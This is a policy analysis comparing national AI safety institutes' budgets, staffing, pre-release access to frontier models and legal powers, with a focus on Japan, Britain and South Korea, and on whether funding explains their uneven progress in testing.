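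A developer that consents to testing before release takes a risk, because testers learn about a product that competitors have not seen and their results may include working instructions for misusing it. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, anyone who obtains the prompt can use it from launch day unless the developer has fixed the fault. The developer has to trust the institute's staff, the security of its computers and everyone who reads the report. Japan's institute would find that trust harder to earn because it has many member organisations.

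The institute also needs computing power, though less than if it ran the model itself. The developer's machines run the model, while the institute supplies simulated networks for an agent to attack, software to record what the agent does, and other models to grade the answers. Testing can involve many attempts. Britain made more than 130,000 in its part of one joint exercise.

The launch date sets the deadline, so evaluators must be ready when the model arrives. South Korea's small team has managed two or three evaluations a month. That might be fast enough for standard tests, but a model with a new ability may need a new test.

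A government can pay for secure offices, computers and evaluators. Consent is harder to buy.

### An agreement on $10 million a year

Japan's Cabinet Office put the American institute's 2024 budget at $10 million and its staff at about 30, with a target of 80. The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate frontier models before release. It was about the same size in 2026, with 34 staff in September and a budget of $10 million to $15 million.

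Japan's institute had about as many staff in April 2026. Its ¥8.8 billion supplementary budget was almost six times the American $10 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. But Japan had no comparable agreement.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The US government has shown that it can control who uses their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At one point in 2026, the government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Developers therefore have good reason to cooperate with US government testers, even under a voluntary agreement.

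Those interventions came after the agreements, so they cannot be why the companies first signed. The institute had other attractions. It is part of NIST, which develops technical standards, and it does joint research with more than 200 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Through this work, the companies can influence the methods that others will use to judge them, and the institute's staff of 30 can draw on outside expertise.

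An agreement does not prove that the testing is thorough. About 30 people probably cannot examine a model as widely as the 90 experts at Britain's institute. But they can get access to models before release, which Japan's institute could not do with a similar number of staff.

South Korea's institute took part in evaluating AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly used them. A small institute can evidently test early when a domestic organisation wants its help, but this advantage is modest because the companies with the most capable models are abroad.

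### Britain loses its place in the queue

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said it was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

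Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and offered it only to a set of American organisations. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to the institute.

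The White House wanted American agencies to go first and had not asked for a permanent ban. But the delay can have the same effect as a ban if a company launches its model as soon as those agencies finish. British evaluators can still test a public model as ordinary customers, but they have lost the chance to report a fault before anyone can exploit it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. Reuters said in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report.

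Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in a speech in London that month. He said Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. He said the institute had access, for example, to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had withheld from the public because of safety concerns. "Retain" plays down the interruption, but the example is evidence that the institute again had early access to at least one important model.

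Narayan's account also implies that Britain now needs consent from both the developer and Washington. The institute's staff, budget and computers were much the same in September as in August. It had also found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the leading country in testing AI. None of this protected its access, and a new institute would have far less to bargain with. Those strengths may have helped Britain regain access, but neither government has explained the reversal.

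### What companies have promised the six

At least four of the six countries have agreements with AI companies. The table shows what each agreement covers and, separately, what access it gives to unreleased models.

| Date | Parties | What the agreement covers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Japan's institute and Anthropic | Sharing information, developing tests, exchanging views | Not among the main terms |
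| June 2026 | Singapore's IMDA and Microsoft | Developing tests together | The parties will explore ways to access frontier models |
| October 2026 | Singapore's digital ministry and Anthropic | Technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models | Anthropic ruled out priority access |
| By 2026 | South Korea's institute and OpenAI | Testing with Korean-language data | No public promise; the institute's director calls early access unsolved |
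| By 2026 | Canada's institute and Cohere | Cooperation | Terms unclear |

The list may be incomplete. South Korea's institute has several agreements, for example, but the source that mentions them describes only the one with OpenAI. France and India may also have agreements.

Japan's memorandum is the most clearly documented. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Prime Minister Takaichi on 29 October 2025, and the institute and the company signed the memorandum the same day. Japan's Cabinet Office lists three main areas of cooperation:

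- sharing information and good practice on evaluating models
- developing tools and benchmarks (standard sets of tests) to measure models' abilities and risks
- exchanging views on trends in AI and future technical development

Japan's institute could learn a lot from Anthropic without testing an unreleased model. Anthropic could explain how it tests whether its models help with cyberattacks, and the institute could contribute tests in Japanese. But the institute would still rely on the company's account of its own model, which Britain set out to avoid when it founded the first AI safety institute.

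Under the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan, Japan's institute would check whether people could misuse new products from companies that had signed memoranda. The plan does not say that Anthropic had agreed to provide its products before release. Its memorandum gives the institute a contact at the company, but the institute must still persuade Anthropic that an additional test is worth the trouble.

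The Singaporean state invests in Anthropic and buys from it but still has no priority access to unreleased models, which suggests that commercial ties are not enough to secure such access either. Singapore's evaluators can help improve tests under the October agreement, but they may have to wait until a model is launched to run them.

Companies also have a practical reason to limit the number of testers. If ten institutes each took a week in turn, they would delay a launch by ten weeks. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay, but the developer would have to support ten teams and protect ten sets of results. At a Japanese government hearing in November 2026, Anthropic Japan asked for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count in several countries. Under such a system, a small institute might receive the results of someone else's test. That would save money, but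 the institute would need enough expertise to judge the results and the right to ask for more.

### What Mythos access the six obtained

Anthropic's Mythos models made early access an urgent question. The company gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model it announced in April 2026. A country without access could not just wait a few weeks and test the model as a customer.

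Singapore issued security advice to companies and later signed its agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic. By October it had advice, contacts and a possible route to testing, but no promise that its evaluators would get early access to the next Mythos model.

Japan revised its Basic Plan for AI with Mythos in mind. On 9 November Takaichi then told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review its AI law. The next day Japan's digital minister said the government would use the institute's knowledge to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information, 日本時事新聞 reported. These steps could help Japan obtain results from Britain or the United States, but they do not give it access to Mythos.

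France had its advisory council's note on Mythos, but the EU may have obtained tests of two leading American models. Levy reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though this is unconfirmed. If the report is right, EU law secured these tests in the same month that Britain's voluntary arrangement broke down.

The responses of these three countries don't show what South Korea, Canada and India sought. South Korea's institute had evaluators who could have tested whether Mythos helps with cyberattacks, but its director's remark about early access suggests that having willing staff was not enough to get it.

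### What Japan's draft law would change

Japan's current AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, gives the government little power over developers. Under Article 16, the government can gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then offer guidance or advice, but companies face no penalty for refusing to help. A Cabinet Office working group reported in November 2026 that some companies had declined to cooperate with an Article 16 inquiry.

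The working group began its review on 28 October. It heard from six companies on 11 November, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and produced an outline a week later. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline has five parts:

- Providers of highly capable AI must take measures to keep it safe.
- They must report serious harm and answer government requests for information.
- The government can recommend safety measures and then order them.
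- Providers that break the reporting rules or disobey an order face penalties.
- The AI safety institute gets a larger role.

The rules would target models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and models that might behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. The working group has not decided how capable a model must be to qualify. The EU and California set thresholds based on the computation used in training, at 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. One member of the group warned that developers will need less computation over time, and said the law should therefore also consider what a model can do. Somebody would then have to measure those abilities, and the institute would be the obvious choice.

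Foreign providers would have to comply if use of their services in Japan rose above a certain level. Without that rule, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies, even though the most capable models come from elsewhere.

On 27 November the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that it would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wanted to submit it to parliament soon. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) says the maximum penalties would be a fine of ¥100 million (about $628,000) and a year in prison, and that officials could inspect companies' premises. These details come from a small outlet and need confirmation. The fine would be less than two-thirds of California's $1 million maximum, and a large developer could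 easily afford it, so the threat of prison or an inspection might matter more.

None of the five parts of the working group's outline requires a developer to hand over a model before release. The test for foreign providers also counts against access before release, because an unreleased model has no users in Japan. The government might still use its power to request information from a provider whose older models are popular there, but it is unclear from the outline whether that power would cover a model in development. A company could also keep its most capable model out of Japan, but that would not protect Japan from an attacker using the model abroad.

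The working group is considering how to treat research and development as well as finished services, so the final bill could go further. Anthropic Japan supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a service launches, which would rule out requiring developers to give the institute early access.

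The institute already evaluates models, according to the working group's outline, but even with a strong law it would need secure facilities and more evaluators to use early access. The planned growth to 60 staff would help if enough of the recruits are engineers. South Korea has a similar gap between law and access, because its AI Basic Act gives its institute a mandate but does not require developers to submit to the institute's tests.

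### Testing after launch

An institute without early access can still do useful work on released models. Open models lag behind closed ones, and the AI Security Institute has measured the lag in cybersecurity. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

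If a developer launches a closed model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, an institute that tests it in the first week is too late to warn the developer before launch. But its government may still have four months or more to prepare before anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. For hospitals and banks that need to repair their software, those months may be more useful than the institute getting access a few days early.

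Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain's institute should rely less on early access to models and help build a market of companies that test AI for others, with government-approved testers for critical infrastructure. A small institute could do some of this too, by choosing the tests and checking the companies' work.

An institute cannot test a model as a customer after launch if the developer never releases it to the public. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so foreign institutes could not test it this way. Until an open model matches it, they depend on the developer, the US government, or a partner that has access and is willing to share its findings.

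## How much of the uneven pace money explains

Money explains much of why Britain's institute is bigger than the six that followed it, but much less of why only some of the six can test models. South Korea and Canada founded their institutes in the same month and give them similar amounts each year, yet by April 2026 South Korea's had evaluated 42 models while Canada's had mostly funded research. Singapore runs its own tests without any published new funding.

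### Seven institutes side by side

The table shows the number of calendar months from each institute's founding to December 2026. The steps of testing ability are guidance (1), joint tests (2), an institute's own tests of released models (3) and tests of frontier models before release (4).

| Country | Months since founding | Staff at about 12 months | Staff at about 24 months | New money per year | Step reached |
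|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 37 | About 130 | Over 200 | £66 million | 4 |
| Japan | 34 | Unknown | About 30, some part-time | £1.9 million, then a one-off £44 million | 3 |
| Singapore | 31 | Unknown | Unknown | None published | 3, mainly on small models |
| South Korea | 25 | Unknown | 6 evaluators; total unknown | £4.8 million | 3 |
| Canada | 25 | Unknown | Unknown | £5.5 million | Between 2 and 3 |
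| France | 23 | Unknown | Not yet due | None identified | 3, through member bodies |
| India | 23 | Unknown | Not yet due | £340,000, for outside grants | Unknown |

The three known staffing figures for the 24-month mark all date from an institute's 22nd month, which makes them easier to compare. By then Britain had more than 200 people, Japan had about 30, and South Korea had six evaluators and an unknown number of other staff. Only Britain has a published headcount from around its first anniversary, so outsiders cannot calculate how fast the others grew between their first and second years.

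The last column also needs careful reading. Japan is on the third step because of tests its institute described in October 2026, and six months earlier it would have been on the second. France's placement is generous because it credits INESIA with evaluators who work for its members. India's agencies have published guidance on AI, but nothing public shows what the institute itself has done.

The pound figures come from these conversions:

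| Country | Original sum | Rate per pound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, fiscal 2024 | ¥380 million | ¥200 | £1.9 million |
| Japan, fiscal 2025 | ¥8.8 billion | ¥200 | £44 million |
| South Korea | 8.9 billion won | About 1,840 won | £4.8 million |
| Canada | C$50 million ÷ 5 years | About C$1.8 | £5.5 million a year |
| India | ₹20.46 crore ÷ 5 years | ₹120 | £340,000 a year |
| Singapore (left out of the first table) | S$50 million ÷ 5 years | About S$1.7 | Nearly £6 million a year |

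The first table omits Singapore's grant because the Digital Trust Centre had it before becoming an AI safety institute. The exchange rate for the South Korean won is implied by the 121.6 billion won that Lee Jeong-heon's office gave for the British budget.

Britain's institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025–26. In October 2025 DSIT (2025), the department that houses it, planned £60 million for each of the following four years to "maintain current operations", a 9% cut before inflation. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the institute was aiming for 300 staff. With that many, £60 million would come to £200,000 each, compared with £330,000 for each of the present 200. A year later HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year, or about £330,000 for each of 300 staff.

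### The funding argument

Japan's Cabinet Office made a simple version of the funding argument when it blamed a shortage of staff and money for the Japanese institute's failure to produce anything but guides. Lee's office compared budgets in a similar way, although Lee also blamed the South Korean institute's position inside ETRI. Applied to all seven countries, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

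1. Money built the British institute.
2. The six later institutes had far less money.
3. The institutes with less money built less.
4. Therefore no country can copy the British model cheaply.

The Cabinet Office's figures only partly support its statement that Japan's institute had overwhelmingly fewer staff and less money than its British and American counterparts. Its table gives the American institute about 30 people in 2024, and Japan's had 31 two years later. The two were similar in size by these counts, but the American budget was about four times the ¥380 million listed for Japan.

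### What money did for Britain

Britain committed its first £100 million before it had a team to spend it, which fits the funding argument. But the money came with better pay, a prime minister's interest and a chair who could hire quickly, so Britain's history alone cannot show which of the four mattered most.

Britain's institute also reached the highest step of testing ability long before it grew to its present size of about 200 people. When it began testing models before release in early 2024, it had added 23 researchers since October 2023. Its later growth let it study more dangers in more depth.

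Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays. Something besides money must have attracted these recruits, and early access to unreleased models was probably part of it. An institute without that access would have to offer more pay or a different kind of work.

### Whether the six really had less

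According to published budgets, Britain has 12 times as much new money a year as Canada, about 14 times as much as South Korea and nearly 200 times as much as India's safety programme. But new money understates the resources of institutes that governments built out of existing bodies, because LNE's evaluators, ETRI's researchers and NTU's scientists already had salaries and laboratories. France could carry out evaluations through LNE without giving INESIA a budget, whereas Britain had to hire most of its evaluators.

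Announced totals also differ from actual spending. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it spent. For 2025–26 it planned £184 million for another research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but its annual report shows £152 million, 17% less (DSIT, 2026). A new programme can fall much further short than a department with a settled budget, as India's AI mission did when it spent 3.5% of its first year's budget.

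France may be another example of delay. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an autumn 2024 paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that LNE and Inria had announced an "AI Evaluation" programme in May 2024. Inria's €13.5 million programme of the same name began in October 2026. If the two are the same project, it launched 29 months after it was announced.

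The six institutes therefore did have smaller budgets, but the published budgets are a poor guide to how much each could spend in a given year. For most of the six, nobody has published the spending figures that would show this.

### Whether less money meant less testing

Britain has the most money and the greatest testing ability, and India has little money and no published tests. Among the countries in between, testing ability does not follow money. Canada has more new money per year than South Korea but has done less testing of its own. Singapore has not announced any new money and is level with South Korea on the four steps, though it has tested a narrower range of dangers.

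Seven countries are too few to settle the question statistically. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With seven independent cases, it must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These seven are not independent, because the later institutes all knew of Britain's example and most of them test models together. Several of the budgets are unknown, and the four steps rank the institutes but don't measure how far apart they are. Any correlation would also depend heavily on Britain, whose regular budget is at least 12 times that of any other country in the table.

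The number of models tested does not support the funding argument either. DSIT said in its July 2026 annual report that the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models in 16 months, with six evaluators and a fourteenth of the British institute's budget. But the two institutes were doing different work. South Korea probably ran many models through a standard set of questions, while Britain's tests included long simulated cyberattacks and attempts to get round models' safeguards before release.

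Money matters most for how thoroughly an institute can test a model. In July 2026, the British institute said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It warned that developers and policymakers could underestimate a model if they gave it too little computing power during a test. An agent that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed if given a day.

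A year earlier, the two models in the international network's exercise with agents had stopped improving before they had used a million tokens, which suggested that small institutes could save money by ending tests at that point. But the British warning implies that a limit chosen for the models of 2025 could make newer models look safer than they are. An institute with five GPU servers can run the same test as Britain and get a more reassuring result because it had to stop sooner.

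The third premise is therefore too broad. Having less money has not always stopped institutes from testing models, but it probably limits how intensively they can test each one.

### What a small copy would cost

Whether a country can copy the British model cheaply depends on how much of it the country wants. The cost of existing teams gives a rough price for a small testing team. At Britain's £330,000 per person, a team of 30 would cost about £10 million a year. The American centre had 34 people in September 2026 and between $10 million and $15 million in funding, or roughly £220,000 to £330,000 per person. At those rates, a team of 30 would cost £6.6 million to £10 million.

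That is more than the annual budget of South Korea's or Canada's institute, but less than a quarter of Japan's £44 million. It is about a tenth of the ₹1,200 crore that India cut from its AI mission's budget in 2025–26. Any of the six governments could find that much money if it wanted a testing team enough.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software. A new institute can download it for free and spend its money on people and new tests. Britain also has priority access to public supercomputers, which is not counted in the £330,000 per person. A country without similar access would have to buy or borrow computing power for its most demanding tests.

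CSIS expected cooperation to reduce costs further, but warned that it also takes staff time and possibly money. That burden is much heavier for a small institute. One evaluator working full time on a joint exercise would be a sixth of South Korea's evaluation team but no more than 1% of Britain's technical staff.

### Pay, hosts, sponsors, access and aims

If money does not explain the differences among the six institutes, the main alternative explanations are pay rules, the host organisation, political sponsorship, access to models and what each government wanted. Four comparisons help to separate these explanations, because in each one an important factor stayed roughly the same.

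| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Canada | Founding month and annual budget | Host and purpose | Host or aims |
| United States and Japan, before Japan's large budget | About 30 staff | Location of the leading developers; American budget about four times as large | Access, perhaps helped by money |
| Britain in August and September 2026 | Staff, budget and computers | A White House request to delay access | Access |
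| India's safety programme and the rest of its AI mission | Ministry and public pay rules | Share of the budget | Political priorities |

South Korea and Canada come closest to a matched pair. South Korea put its institute inside a state laboratory, while Canada gave more than half the money to CIFAR for academic research. After two years, South Korea had its own evaluators and Canada had a wider range of research, which is largely what each government had funded.

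Comparing the two institutes cannot separate the effect of the host from that of the aim, because each government chose a host that suited its aim. Japan offers a little evidence that the host can hold an institute back once the aim changes. The government wanted its institute to bring ministries and research bodies together, and the institute had trouble directing any of them. When the Cabinet Office decided that Japan needed a testing institute after all, the old arrangement hindered the change.

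South Korea's lead over Japan does not clearly add to the evidence that the host matters, even though Japan's latest budget is nine times as large. South Korea did most of its 42 evaluations before Japan could have spent much of that ¥8.8 billion. The only earlier sum that the Cabinet Office listed for Japan was £1.9 million, well below South Korea's £4.8 million in 2026. Japan therefore probably had both a less suitable host and less money while South Korea was doing most of its evaluations.

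ETRI also shows that a host can help an institute start quickly but hold it back later. ETRI supplied researchers within weeks, but Lee argued, according to 김, that an institute inside ETRI could not recruit enough specialists or evaluate models independently.

More basically, aims matter because the institutes did not all set out to do the same work. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reported on an expert workshop whose participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate others. France and India chose coordination and never set out to build laboratories, so counting their lack of laboratories as a failure would make the funding argument look stronger than it is.

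The institutes turned out to differ more than early studies suggested. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, grouped Japan's institute with the British and American ones as "technical government institutions". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* quoted the same study's view that governments had adopted the institutes "in a similarly shaped way". That was a reasonable reading of their mandates at the time, but eighteen months later Japan's Cabinet Office said that its institute could not carry out evaluations.

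A lack of money may have led France to choose a modest aim, since it had to cut posts elsewhere to create new ones at its security secretariat. India's AI mission, however, could have paid the salaries of ten evaluators with less than 1% of its reduced budget, so a lack of money does not explain India's modest aim.

India's choice suggests that money is often a result of political interest, not a separate cause. The British institute got its money because of Sunak's interest, and Takaichi's instruction came in the same month as Japan's ¥8.8 billion. South Korea's institute has a legal mandate but no comparable sponsor, and the mandate does not appear to have brought it many evaluators. In Britain, Japan and South Korea, support from the head of government predicted a large budget better than a legal mandate did.

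The Japanese institute blamed limits on civil servants' pay for its trouble recruiting, and Britain's higher salaries fit that explanation. The matched comparisons can't test it directly because nobody has published salaries for all these institutes. There may also be too few qualified people at any salary. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea had public programmes to train AI, chip and security specialists but none for people who check whether AI is trustworthy. ThinkforBL sells such training, so Park has an interest in making this claim, but such a shortage would explain why a larger budget might not fill posts quickly.

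Unlike the other three steps, the fourth depends on access to models. The American centre tested unreleased models on a small budget, and Britain temporarily lost early access without losing any staff or money. Developers also had their own reasons to support the American institute. CSIS reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to make the institute permanent in law and give it the necessary resources. Higher spending by Japan or Canada would not give American companies the same interest in a foreign institute.

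Access to models does not explain the differences at the lower steps, because anyone can test a model that is free to download. South Korea and Singapore did so while institutes elsewhere were still writing guides or awarding grants.

### Japan's £44 million

Japan's experience from 2026 onwards is the nearest thing to a test of whether money explains the uneven pace. Its new ¥8.8 billion is worth nearly three-quarters of what DSIT planned to give the British institute in 2026–27. The year before, Japan's £1.9 million was about one thirty-fifth of the British budget. If Japan spreads the new sum over three years, it will have about a quarter of the £60 million a year that DSIT originally planned for Britain, or 15% of the £100 million a year Britain would have if it spent its extra money over the same period. Either way, the gap between the two budgets is now less than tenfold.

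The institute's host and legal position did not change when the money arrived, so the test controls for those rival explanations, but not for political sponsorship. The prime minister demanded a much larger institute in the same month, and the Cabinet Office then asked ministries to lend staff.

If the institute grows quickly and builds its own testing programme, the prime minister's support will be part of the explanation, along with money. If it does not, a large sum and a powerful sponsor will not have been enough to produce a laboratory, and the most likely obstacles will be pay rules, the host and the supply of specialists.

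The first signs are mixed. The latest published headcount, in September 2026, was still 31, although that figure may have been out of date. By October the institute had tested how well released models could write code for cyberattacks, which it was not doing in April. The new money may have paid for computing power or outside help. The July reorganisation, which created a team for evaluation and research, could also explain the change.

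The Cabinet Office's targets are 60 staff by the end of March 2027 and 100 during the financial year that begins in April 2028, which set dates for judging what happens next. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but setting them in advance makes it harder to fit an explanation to whatever happens.

| By | Evidence for the funding explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 55 or more staff, about half of them engineers; the institute's own staff test several newly released models | 44 staff or fewer; contractors or partner bodies still do most of the testing |
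| End of 2028 | 90 or more staff; a working test facility; regular tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers within weeks of a model's release | Fewer than 60 staff although most of the money is spent; guides are still the main output |

The lower threshold for March 2027 is 44 staff, which is the present 31 plus the 13 officials the Cabinet Office hoped to borrow. An institute of that size could have filled all its new posts with borrowed officials and hired no more engineers. Results between the two columns would not support either side.

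Whether an institute tests models before release should not count as evidence either way, because that depends on the developers and perhaps on the White House. Japan could build an excellent laboratory by 2028 and still have to wait until each model is released to test it.

The timing of recruitment will help to show whether budget or salary limits slowed hiring at Japan's institute. If hiring speeds up in 2027 while the salary limits remain, money explains more of the change. If it speeds up only after Japan lets the institute pay more, the limits were probably the obstacle. If the accounts show that the institute cannot spend its ¥8.8 billion, a shortage of money is not its main problem.

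If Japan misses its targets, funding could still be the explanation, because it is harder to recruit with a one-off sum than with a regular grant. Britain's first £100 million was also an initial sum, but DSIT later planned the institute's budget four years ahead. If stability turns out to be the problem, a finance ministry might build more testing ability with a regular £10 million a year than with £44 million all at once.

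### Australia as a further case

Australia did some testing before it had an institute. In 2024, CSIS listed it as a member of the international network that might set up an institute later. Its government borrowed researchers from the national science agency for the network's second exercise, and in the third it ran hacking tests alongside Britain and the European Commission. Australia therefore reached the second step, joint testing, by using existing researchers, without having to fund an institute.

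In late 2025 the Australian government announced an institute with A$29.9 million, or about £15 million at A$2 to the pound. Spread over four years, that would be about £3.7 million a year, less than South Korea or Canada provides. At the British cost per person, it would support 11 people.

Australia has a baseline that the six lack, because its testing before the new money is on record. What its borrowed researchers could do in 2025 can be compared with what the institute's own staff can do in 2027. If a team of about 11 is regularly testing released models by then, a modest budget will have been enough to move Australia up a step. If the institute still relies on the science agency's researchers for its tests, the agency will deserve more credit for Australia's testing ability than the A$29.9 million.
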